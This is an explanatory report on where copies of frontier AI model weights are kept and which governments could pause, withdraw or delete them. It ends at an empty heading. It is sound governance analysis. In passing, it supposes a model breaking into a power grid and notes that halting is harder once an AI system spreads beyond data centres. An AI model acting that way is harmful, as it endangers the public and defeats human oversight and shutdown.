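# Where Frontier AI Model Weights Are Kept and Which Governments Could Order a Shutdown

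## Model weights, shutdowns and the bases of state authority

A frontier AI model is one of the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models. It is stored as a set of files on computers in data centers. The developer, the company that trained the model and controls its release, usually needs many copies of those files. Some are used to answer users' requests, some are backups, and a cloud company or government agency may hold others. The copies can be in several countries at once, and each country has its own laws about what it may order a company to switch off or destroy.

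In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to pull two models worldwide within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Which governments could do the same to another model, and which could have one destroyed, depends partly on the technical properties of the weight files and partly on rules of international law that are about a century old.

### What weights are

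A language model is a neural network, a very long series of arithmetic operations that turns input text into output text. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in that arithmetic. *What are Weights*, a glossary entry from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), defines them as the numerical parameters that set the strength of the connections between artificial neurons. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to reduce the model's errors, and the final values hold what the model has learned.

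People often confuse a model's weights with its training data, its code and the chips it runs on. The training data is the text and images the model learned from, and the finished model runs without it. The code describes how many layers the network has and which operations happen in what order, but it produces nonsense without the weights. The chips do the arithmetic, and one kind can often replace another.

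Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how separate a model's weights, training data and chips can be. Anyone may download its weights, according to *Kimi K3*, its page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Yet NVIDIA, the chipmaker, lists the size and collection method of the model's training data as undisclosed. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the team behind a popular program for running models, gives the same launch command for chips from NVIDIA and its rival AMD.

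The weights therefore matter most to a government that wants to stop a model. Erasing every copy of them would end the model, although a developer that still had the data, code and chips could pay to train a similar one. A finished model would keep working if only its training data were erased. Thieves value the weights too. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the American research organization RAND, treats them as a system's core intellectual property and warns that anyone who steals them may be able to replicate the model.

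Most people who use a frontier model never receive its weights. They type a request into a website or an app, and a server runs the model (a step known as inference) and sends back an answer. Rozenshtein points out that when Anthropic serves a model this way, the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Such a model is closed-weight, meaning that it stays with the developer and its chosen hosts, who can cut a user off at any moment. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) warns that countries without a frontier developer of their own can lose access within days and without notice.

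Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run its weights. Developers of such models usually keep the training data and full training code private, as ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* explains, but nobody needs them to run the model. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that a developer cannot rescind access to weights once it has published them. A download site can remove the files, but people who already have them can keep sharing them. An order to a single company can therefore have a large effect on a closed-weight model but very little on an open-weight one.

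### How large the files are, and how large the computers

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. One trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes. A network link of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, so at full speed it would transfer the weights in just under 27 minutes. They would also fit on a single portable drive.

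Real file sizes closely match the calculation. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) lists a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba at 56.9 gibibytes in its 16-bit version and 29.0 in its 8-bit version (a gibibyte is about 7 percent more than a gigabyte). The calculation gives 55.9 and 27.9. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured the download of an earlier Moonshot model with one trillion parameters at 958.52 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but stores most of them in 4 bits, so it takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Developers of closed-weight models rarely publish parameter counts, so one trillion is only a convenient round figure for them. Even a model ten times as large would cross the same link in under five hours.

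Running the model takes far more equipment than storing it. The vLLM team reports that Kimi K3 barely fits on one NVIDIA DGX B300, a server with eight of the company's most powerful chips, and that it needs at least 16 chips of the previous generation. These machines are expensive and draw a lot of power, but a single server fits in an ordinary building and could be hidden. A model serving millions of people is hard to hide because it takes thousands of such servers, along with the buildings, power lines and cooling to support them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China together control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems.

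A government's options depend on whether the weights are stored or running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates shutting down an AI system as relatively straightforward, technically, while it is confined to data centers, and as much harder once it has spread to other machines such as personal computers. Authorities can find the data centers. An idle copy on a drive is harder to find because it uses no power, and it needs only a suitable server to run again.

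### Pause, withdrawal and deletion

People who talk about "shutting down" a model may have any of three outcomes in mind.

- A pause stops inference or training while the weights stay where they are. The operator, meaning the company that runs the data center or cloud service, can load the files again later and carry on.
- A withdrawal ends access to the model in one market or for one group of users. The model may go on running for everyone else, including the developer's own staff.
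- A deletion destroys every copy of the weights. If the copies are encrypted, destroying every copy of the keys has the same effect, because nobody can read the files without them.

Withdrawals, pauses and deletions differ in how easily a government can verify and reverse them. Officials can check a withdrawal remotely by trying to use the service, but to check a pause they need to know what the machines in a data center are doing. To check a deletion, they need a complete list of copies, since one forgotten backup is enough to undo it. A government can lift a pause or a withdrawal within days, while a wrongful deletion may cost the developer the full price of training.

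The usual vocabulary obscures these differences. In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) objects that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping an AI system sound like an engineering problem, when the hard part is deciding who may stop what and on what evidence. Perez adds that where many actors share control, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar. In the terms above that is a pause, and it leaves the weights untouched. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

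### The grounds on which a state claims authority

In international law, a state's jurisdiction is its authority over people, things and events. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make binding rules, and enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel people to obey them. Some writers treat the power of courts to decide cases as a third kind. A state may make rules about matters outside its borders only if it has some connection to them. Four kinds of connection matter for AI models.

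Suppose a company from country A keeps a copy of its model in a data center in country B and sells access to users in country C.

Country B is the host state, where the copy is physically stored, so it can rely on territory. The *Restatement (Fourth)*, an influential American summary of the law excerpted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, recognizes a state's power to make rules for persons, property and conduct within its territory, and a server is property. Territory is the least disputed basis for authority, and it favors the United States, which has an estimated 54 percent of the world's computing capacity, according to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025).

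Country A, the developer's home state, can rely on nationality. A state may regulate its nationals abroad, and the encyclopedia entry *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) confirms that nationals include companies. If the home state of the company that runs the server hall is a fourth country, D, then D also has a claim. Some states also regulate foreign subsidiaries that their companies control, which is more controversial.

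Country C has the users but not the company or the server. It can rely on effects, the idea that a state may regulate foreign conduct that has substantial consequences on its territory. American courts developed this basis in competition cases in the 1940s, and European authorities have since used it against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Its limits are unsettled. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by European and Chinese lawyers, observes that one can argue that almost everything online affects almost everything else.

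Finally, any country might claim that the model threatens its security. The protective principle lets a state make rules about conduct abroad that endangers its vital interests. China's data law applies this principle by imposing liability for data processing abroad that harms China's national security. According to Kamminga, nobody contests the principle, but the conditions for using it are poorly defined. It would seem to cover a foreign model that is breaking into a country's power grid, but it is much less clear whether it covers a model that is merely capable of doing so.

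All of these claims can be valid at once. Van Benthem and colleagues find no customary rule for ranking them, and Kamminga remarks that in practice states pick whichever ground suits their policy. States also resist each other's claims. Britain and the EU have "blocking statutes", laws that forbid compliance with certain foreign measures, so one government can order a company to do something that another forbids.

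### Making a rule and enforcing it abroad

Enforcement follows a much stricter rule. It goes back to the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which France disputed Turkey's right to try a French national over a collision at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that, unless some rule permits it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". This is still the law, and Kamminga calls enforcement on foreign soil without the host state's consent "absolutely unlawful". A host state can consent by treaty or case by case. States sometimes break the rule. In 1985, French agents sank a Greenpeace ship in New Zealand, and France later apologized and agreed to pay compensation.

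A state may fine a foreign firm, but it cannot send police to the firm's server hall abroad. Britain's enforcement of its online safety law shows how much this limit can matter. Griffiths (2026), the online safety director of the British regulator Ofcom, told a parliamentary committee in October that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, for a total of more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000. One fine, of £520,000, went to the message board 4chan, whose lawyer answered a renewed demand for payment with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, as Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reported.

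*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, by that lawyer (Byrne, 2026), is hardly neutral, but the passages it quotes are revealing. In dismissing 4chan's suit against Ofcom, a US federal court remarked that Britain would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, since 4chan says it has no presence abroad. American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, conceded to members of Parliament that if foreign courts get in the way, at some point "we won't be able to recover that money".

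Such fines can still put pressure on a frontier developer. Griffiths explains that most of the firms Ofcom has pursued so far are small and based overseas. If a company has assets in Britain, as the biggest technology companies typically do, Ofcom can obtain a court judgment and send bailiffs. A large AI company with offices, customers and bank accounts in a country has a lot to lose there, so the state may be able to pressure it to act even if every copy of its weights is somewhere else, beyond the state's reach.

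A state can also act indirectly by ordering a company on its own soil to do something to computers that the company controls abroad. Van Benthem and colleagues describe states collecting foreign data in this way, and leave open whether the practice is changing the customary rule. Even a sound claim of this kind does not guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues stress that turning a claim into actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

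To judge whether a particular government could stop a particular model, a reader therefore has to answer four questions, in this order:

1. Where are the copies? A government that misses one may achieve a pause or a withdrawal, but it cannot achieve a deletion.
2. Who has authority over each copy? Usually this means the host state, the home states of the developer and the operator, and perhaps others with a claim based on effects or security.
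3. Under what power could that government act? Jurisdiction in international law only permits a state to make a rule. Some law of its own must still authorize officials to give the order.
4. Can the order be carried out? Someone within the government's reach must be able to stop the machines, close the accounts or destroy the files, and must either be willing to do it or have no choice.

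## Listing every copy of a model and where it sits

A developer can list every copy of its model, and where each one is, from its own records. Outsiders have to piece the list together from product pages, press releases and occasional news reports, so their version will have gaps. The table below lists the kinds of copy to look for when a model is closed-weight. It leaves out stolen copies, which a developer may not know about.

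| Copy | Who holds it | How it got there | What outsiders can usually learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from training | The developer, on its own or rented machines | The training software saves them automatically | Which company supplies the computers, less often which site |
| Copies serving the developer's own customers | The developer, on its own or rented machines | The developer sends the finished weights to each site | Whether the developer offers to keep inference in one country |
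| Copies in partner clouds | The cloud company, or the developer using the cloud company's machines | The developer supplies them under a contract | Who runs the service, and sometimes the region |
| Backups | The developer or a storage company | Someone copies them from the training or serving systems | Very little |
| Copies on classified networks | A government agency or its contractor | Hand delivery or another approved transfer | Sometimes, that the copy exists |
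| Copies lent to evaluators | The testing organization, if it needs a copy at all | The developer hands them over for a test | That a test took place |

### Training clusters and saved checkpoints

The first complete copies of a model are made during training. A training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and some of the chips fail. The software therefore saves the state of the run at regular intervals so that engineers can restart from the last save instead of the beginning. Each save, called a checkpoint, contains all the model's weights at that moment. Late checkpoints may be almost as capable as the finished model.

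A checkpoint is usually much bigger than the finished model. Adam, a very common training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter, and the software normally keeps a high-precision copy of the parameter as well. At 4 bytes per number, a checkpoint of a model with one trillion parameters takes up 12 terabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the finished weights at 16 bits. The running averages are only useful for continuing training, so anyone who has a checkpoint can discard them and run the model with the rest. An order to delete a model would therefore have to cover its checkpoints, along with any versions the developer trained further for special purposes.

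Anthropic trains its models at least partly on rented computers. It partnered with Google in 2023 and has used Google's infrastructure for training. In October 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would get access to up to one million TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and to well over a gigawatt of capacity during 2026. In April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced several more gigawatts starting in 2027, partly through Google's cloud services and partly through TPUs that the chip company Broadcom will supply. The TPUs from Broadcom could be housed outside Google's data centers, so a complete list of those data centers might miss some of Anthropic's checkpoints.

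*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) reports that much frontier training takes place in the clouds of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, through partnerships with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google is unusual because it develops the Gemini models, designs the chips and owns the cloud. When Anthropic rents a gigawatt of computing capacity from Google, both companies have reasons to announce it, but Google can move Gemini's weights between its own data centers without telling anybody.

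### Copies that answer customers' requests

When a model is ready for release, the developer sends the weights to every site that will serve it. Each group of chips that answers requests loads a complete copy into its memory. If each group used 64 chips, 100,000 chips could hold about 1,560 copies. These copies are lost when the power goes off, but the operator keeps the files in storage and can load them again. An inventory therefore needs to list each site that stores the files and name whoever can read and load them there, but it doesn't need to count every group of chips.

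Several companies may sell the same model. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model for technical work, lists four outlets: Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry (Microsoft's service for renting AI models). The small print labels versions as "Anthropic managed", "Google managed" or "Anthropic hosted", and these labels are among the best public clues to who runs a copy.

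Google Cloud customers can choose between a Google-managed and an Anthropic-managed version of Claude. Google Cloud advertises the Google-managed version for customers who want their data processed within Google's boundary, and requests for it go to Google's endpoint (the network address that receives them), according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. The Anthropic-managed version offers the features of Anthropic's own platform. Its inference also runs on Google Cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, so the name does not mean that the weights are in an Anthropic building.

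Microsoft's customers can choose between two versions of Claude. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes one hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and another hosted on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic operates both.

| Label | Whose machines | Who runs the service |
|---|---|---|
| Google managed | Google's | Google |
| Anthropic managed, on Google Cloud | Google's | Anthropic |
| Hosted on Azure | Microsoft's | Anthropic |
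| Hosted on Anthropic, sold through Microsoft | Anthropic's, which may themselves be rented | Anthropic |

An official who wanted to stop the Google-managed version would start with Google, whose staff run it. For the Azure-hosted version, the official could go to Microsoft, which controls the building and the machines, or to Anthropic, whose engineers control the software. If the model's files are encrypted, the labels don't show which of the two companies holds the keys.

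The labels also show that a cloud company can sell a model without holding its weights. Foundry offers Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, only in the version hosted on Anthropic. Microsoft bills companies that buy Fable 5.2 through Foundry, but Anthropic's machines process their requests. Microsoft's machines run only some of the models in the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku families.

Such an inventory goes out of date quickly. In April 2026, a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's help forum told a customer that the Claude models in Foundry ran on infrastructure hosted by Anthropic, unlike those sold through Amazon and Google (Felix, 2026). Within a few months, Microsoft's Azure data centers began running Claude models for Foundry customers, as Anthropic announced in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. A list based on the April answer would have left out those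 data centers.

### What a region name or a residency promise shows

Cloud companies divide their data centers into regions, usually named after a nearby city or area. A model may run outside the region a customer selects. To use Claude in Foundry, a customer first creates a "resource" in an Azure region to store security and billing settings, then chooses where requests may be processed. With the "Global" setting, requests can go to machines elsewhere, so the chosen region may hold none of the weights. The "US Data Zone" setting keeps inference in the United States. Google Cloud offers a similar choice of global, regional and multi-region endpoints for Claude, according to ERP Today's *Managed Claude on Google Cloud Shows the Model-Governance War Is Heating Up*.

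Data-residency promises are meant to reassure customers about their own data, such as patient records. A promise to store prompts and answers in Germany would not show where the weights are. Guaranteed inference in the EU is much more informative, because the chips that process a request must have the weights in memory. At least one running copy must therefore be in the EU while the service is operating.

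Data residency guarantees make it possible to place some copies in Europe. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the guarantee European companies rely on when they buy Claude through Amazon or Google did not extend to Foundry. It quoted an IT architect at a cancer-care company who uses OpenAI's models through Azure because guaranteed inference in the EU is a key requirement there. Felix also described Claude inference in Amazon's and Google's EU regions. So copies of both Claude and OpenAI models have run in the EU, on machines belonging to American cloud companies. An EU-wide guarantee does not show which member state the copies are in, which matters because that state's police would usually have to enter the building.

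Anthropic charges 10% more for Fable 5.2 requests that must stay in the United States. The surcharge suggests that it reserves the right to process ordinary requests elsewhere, but doesn't show how often it does so or in which countries.

### The o3 weights at Los Alamos

Some copies are kept outside companies. OpenAI worked with Microsoft to install o3 on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The reasoning model was then one of OpenAI's most capable. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory with armed guards and the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after a visit in January 2026.

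Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running on Venado, which had by then moved to a classified network. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) confirmed in December that its reasoning models were on the machine. Neither announcement covers the delivery, so the account of the briefcases depends on Keating's reporting. It is plausible, because a few portable drives can hold a model with trillions of parameters and Los Alamos's computers have no connection to the wider internet.

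Because Venado's network is isolated, OpenAI cannot shut off the copy there remotely, as it can cut off an ordinary customer. Anyone who wanted the copy paused or deleted would have to go through the people who run the machine. The laboratory belongs to the US Department of Energy, and a contractor called Triad National Security manages it for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. The public announcements do not specify who may order a deletion or what happens to the weights when OpenAI retires the model elsewhere.

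The case also shows that counting a model's users is a poor way to count its copies. Scientists at Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, two other nuclear weapons laboratories, also use the model on Venado, which is a shared machine, so those at Lawrence Livermore don't need a copy in California. Los Alamos planned to open two more AI supercomputers, Mission and Vision, in the summer of 2026. A current inventory would have to establish whether either has received a frontier model's weights.

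### Evaluators and backups

Outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities and other properties. They can do much of this without holding a copy, by sending requests to the developer's servers as a customer would. Tests that read or alter the model's internal numbers require closer access, which the developer can provide on its own machines or by handing over the weights. News that an institute tested a model is therefore weak evidence that the weights were ever in the institute's country.

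Backups are the hardest copies to trace because they sit idle and no customer connects to them. A careful company keeps at least one backup far from the original in case of fire or a technical failure, and may well keep it in another country. If the files are encrypted, the inventory should also record where the keys are.

### Narrowing the search with data on computers

When nobody will disclose where a copy of a model is running, data on the location of suitable computers can narrow the possibilities. The most detailed public attempt to collect such data is *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), a University of Oxford census by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu. It covers nine leading public cloud companies, three American, three Chinese and three European, with about 70 percent of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the researchers found 225 cloud regions, 132 of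 which had AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models. These were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suitable for training and nine had only chips suited to inference. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the EU 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

In an earlier census, from October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues went through the websites and customer menus of six cloud companies. They listed every region, mapped its location and recorded which of five NVIDIA chips a customer could rent there. They also interviewed ten experts. They found 187 regions, 101 of which had the chips. The later census covers three more companies, so the difference between the two totals is not a growth rate.

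For an inventory of weights, the census has some serious limits:

- It counts regions, whatever their size. A region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. The cloud companies treat the real numbers as highly confidential, and none of the people interviewed would or could provide them.
- It covers public clouds, where anyone can rent a machine. Private clusters fall outside it, including those that Meta used to train its early Llama models.
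- The 2023 version left out TPUs, the very chips that Google builds and Anthropic rents in such numbers.
- A region is not an address. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that publishes an automated version of the count, notes that each region contains one or more zones, and each zone may contain several data centers.

The census can also mislead, because a region with many accelerators may hold no copy of the model in question, and any of the 93 regions without accelerators could store a backup. It is most useful for ruling out countries as places where the biggest cloud companies run large-scale inference.

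The EU has slightly more regions than the United States but is estimated to have far less AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that in March 2025 the United States hosted around 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputers, measured by performance, and China around 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries. The copies that serve most of a frontier model's traffic are therefore likely to be in the United States, even if others are spread across many countries.

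These shares are rough. The same data put China at about 40 percent in early 2022, and the researchers are unsure whether that reflected a real trend or gaps in their records. Estimates also differ considerably between sources, with Richardson and colleagues putting the United States at 54 percent. Much has been built since March 2025. A supercomputer's location also doesn't establish who owns it or who can use it from abroad.

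### Sites outside the United States

Developers have a stronger reason to keep copies abroad for serving customers than for storing training checkpoints. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that placing inference near users gets them answers faster. A training run has no users waiting, so a developer can put it wherever there is enough electricity. That has often favored the United States, but new American sites can take years to get a grid connection, some counties have halted construction, and several states are considering moratoriums.

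The Gulf states are the most prominent alternative. In May 2025 President Trump announced deals under which Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would host data centers for frontier AI. The region has cheap energy, permissive rules on where to build and large state investment funds, some of which have bought stakes in AI infrastructure. In August 2026 Brookings still qualified its discussion of the projects with "if realized", so listing them as places where frontier weights are kept would be premature. Ordinary cloud data centers already operate in the Gulf, including the three Amazon facilities that Iranian drones damaged in March 2026.

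The new sites' function will matter more for the inventory than their size. A data center that only serves customers needs the finished weights. One that trains frontier models would also accumulate checkpoints, including those of models the developer has not released or announced. Brookings therefore argues for deciding which kinds of work may go to which countries, rather than whether to build abroad at all.

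### Whether developers have to report where weights are

The United States briefly had the beginnings of an official inventory. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report who owned and possessed the weights and how those weights were protected. It also called for reports on the existence and location of very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

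The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for signatories to keep a secure internal register of all the devices and locations where they store unreleased weights. This register is close to the inventory described here, but the company keeps it, and a regulator would have to ask to see it.

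Neither measure gives a government a standing list of copies. An authority that wants one has to get it from the developer, the only party likely to know about the backups, and then check it against the records of cloud companies and of any agencies that have received their own copies of the weights.

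## Working out which governments have authority over each copy

An official who has a list of copies can then ask who could stop each one. A copy depends on several people and companies. One owns the building, another may run the machines, and others hold the passwords or supply the electricity. A government with power over any of them can try to stop the copy through that person or company.

*Beyond Training* (Hawkins et al., 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, divides control over computing power into three levels: the territory where the machines are located, the nationality of the cloud company, and the nationality of the company that supplies the chips. For model weights, the list should also include the developer and the individual employees who have access.

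### What a government can do alone and what needs cooperation

The host state has the most direct route to a shutdown because it controls the land. If its law allows, officials can enter the building, cut the power and remove the machines without the consent of anyone inside. Brookings notes that disabling the cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. These measures can also disrupt unrelated services, because a cloud data center may run software for hospitals and banks, and officials may not know which machines hold the model. Cutting the power only pauses the model, since the files stay in storage. To delete it, officials need someone to identify the files, or they have to destroy every drive in the building.

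A cloud operator can act much more precisely. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it can suspend the account of a customer that breaks the rules, limit the customer's chips or refuse to deploy its model. A government needs the operator's cooperation to use these measures, though it can usually compel a company based in its own territory. The customer may move to a provider in a less strict country, and the measures don't work on machines that a developer owns. Some governments therefore want to influence who the operators are. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act aims to keep non-EU companies from operating clouds for sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press.

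The developer can usually do the most to shut a model down. Its engineers can end a service at sites in several countries, revoke encryption keys and delete files, and they know where the backups are. A government can't do these things by itself, so it has to order the company to do them and back the order with the threat of fines, criminal charges or the seizure of property. Those threats are strongest in the company's home country, where its executives live and it keeps much of its money.

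Governments can also act through individual employees, as China did with Manus, an AI startup founded in Beijing that moved its office to Singapore in July 2025. When Meta announced in December that it was buying Manus, Chinese authorities said they would review the deal because the startup still relied on Chinese talent and technology (Fortune, 2026). They summoned two co-founders who lived in Singapore to a meeting in Beijing, then told them they could not leave China (Bloomberg, *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says*, 2026). Beijing blocked the purchase, and by August Manus was leaving Meta to become independent again (Stanciuc, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*, 2026). The dispute was about who could own a company, so it is only indirect evidence about weights, but it shows that China could still put pressure on the founders after the office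 had moved abroad.

A government that pressures an employee may not be able to use that person's access for long. Colleagues abroad can cancel the employee's password within minutes of hearing about an arrest, and a careful developer would require two people in different countries to approve a deletion. A government can also shut employees out. The US order of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Perez notes that this included the company's own foreign staff.

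Suppliers have limited power over a running copy. The United States can block sales of new AI chips, and its export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. But chips that customers have already installed keep working. Researchers have proposed chips that would need a licence signal to run, or that would shut down if they couldn't confirm their location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that new hardware takes years to design and even longer to replace what is in use.

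Cutting off a site's electricity is a quicker way to shut it down. The authority to do this belongs mostly to the host state, which can order the local grid company to disconnect the site. A site with its own generators or power plant can keep running without the grid.

Withholding updates does little, because a customer that stops receiving new versions can still run the old one. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a dispute over military use of Claude, the federal court for the Northern District of California recorded that a deployed Claude model is static, and that Anthropic can change it only by training a new model to replace it.

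### Who runs data centers outside the United States

When a data center has a foreign operator, the host state shares authority over it with the operator's home state. To measure how common this is, Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries and recorded 775 data center projects in 123 of them, all outside the United States. The projects represented $360 billion of existing and planned investment.

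In mid-2024, the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. If the answer was unclear, they searched by hand. They reviewed every entry themselves and took no information directly from the AI's summaries.

They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services. They first labeled a list of well-known firms as operators by default, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle from the United States and Huawei, Alibaba and China Telecom from China. Then they checked each case and removed companies that had only supplied money or hardware.

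| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other companies from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects but almost half of the total by value, so their projects tended to be larger. The Chinese figures include projects inside China. Outside China, Chinese companies ran 6 percent of projects and 1 percent by value. In 26 countries, American companies accounted for all the investment linked to an operator, and Chinese companies did in another eight. Neither had much visible presence in some large markets, including India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, which had over $10 billion of projects with no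 identifiable American or Chinese operator.

Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's computing power the US government could claim authority over. They started from the 54 percent located in the United States and added the American-run share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76, or 76 percent

Using the figure for AI projects gives 80 percent. These shares cover sites over which the US government could assert a legal claim, including sites where the host state also has one.

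The percentages are rough and could be too low or too high. More than half of the projects had no identified operator. If all of those operators were American, the US share by value would be 84 percent instead of 48. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75 percent. On the other hand, public information on Chinese data centers is scarce, and the researchers warn that this may make the 76 percent too high. Their search question could also inflate that figure, because it mentions partnerships with large companies and is therefore likely to turn up projects involving Microsoft or Amazon.

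Investment is also an imperfect measure of computing power. Construction costs vary between countries, and big buyers get discounts. The total includes planned projects, and 12 percent of all projects had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations. The 54 percent comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, the very large sites used by the biggest technology companies, so it doesn't cover all the world's computers.

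The data is also becoming outdated. Richardson and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026 but stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf deals of May 2025.

For tracing model weights, the definition of an operator matters more than any of these errors. The American list includes Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own servers. Equinix could cut off a customer's electricity, but it couldn't suspend a cloud account as Amazon could. The US government may therefore have quite different kinds of control over two sites that the dataset codes identically.

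The broad finding is still credible. Many countries that built data centers to gain independence have an American company running the most expensive ones.

### One developer with six copies

An invented case shows how these claims combine. A developer incorporated in Delaware, with its engineers in the United States, has six copies of a closed-weight model:

1. **Texas.** The developer owns and runs the site.
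2. **Ireland.** The copy is in an American cloud company's region. The cloud company owns the machines, and the developer's engineers run the model on them remotely.
3. **Japan.** The same cloud company provides a region there on the same terms.
4. **United Arab Emirates.** An Emirati company owns and runs the site. The developer supplies the model under a contract and can log in to stop it.
5. **Norway.** An encrypted backup sits on a drive in a storage company's vault, connected to nothing. All the keys are in Texas.
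6. **Classified network.** A US government agency holds the copy on American soil, and the developer cannot connect to it.

The last of these is realistic. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) states that Anthropic was the first frontier company to deploy its models on the US government's classified networks.

In the table, "alone" means officials could stop the copy without help from the developer or operator, if their own law allows it. "Through" means they could order a company on their territory to stop it. "Pressure" means they could only fine the developer or ban its product locally, and hope the developer complied.

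| Copy | United States | Ireland | Japan | UAE | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Alone | Pressure | Pressure | Pressure | Pressure |
| Ireland | Through the developer or the cloud company | Alone | Pressure | Pressure | Pressure |
| Japan | Through the developer or the cloud company | Pressure | Alone | Pressure | Pressure |
| UAE | Through the developer | Pressure | Pressure | Alone | Pressure |
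| Norway | Through the developer, which holds the keys | Pressure | Pressure | Pressure | Alone |
| Classified network | Alone | None | None | None | None |
| **All six?** | **Yes, while the developer can still stop the UAE copy** | **No** | **No** | **No** | **No** |

Each host state can stop the copy on its own soil, but only the developer's home state can stop all six, and it can do so without sending anyone abroad. If the US government ordered the developer to shut down the copy in Ireland, engineers in the United States would do it over the network.

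The Norwegian backup is the most unusual case because the drive and its encryption keys are in different countries. Norwegian police could seize the drive and keep anyone from using it, but they couldn't read it. American officials could have the keys in Texas destroyed, which would effectively delete the backup without anyone touching the drive.

Stopping the local copy may also achieve less than a host state wants. If Ireland shut down the machines near Dublin, the cloud company might send Irish users' requests to Japan, and the users would notice only a slight delay. To cut off their access, Ireland would also have to order a withdrawal.

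The American position in this example depends on two companies, the developer and the cloud company. If the developer were French and kept its engineers and all its keys in France, the United States could still stop the copies in Texas and on the classified network by itself, and it could still reach the copies in Ireland and Japan through the cloud company. It would lose its authority over the copies in the UAE and Norway, and France would gain a claim to authority over every copy the developer controlled. Anyone applying the table to a real model should therefore check the developer's and the operator's nationalities separately.

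### When the home state's reach fails

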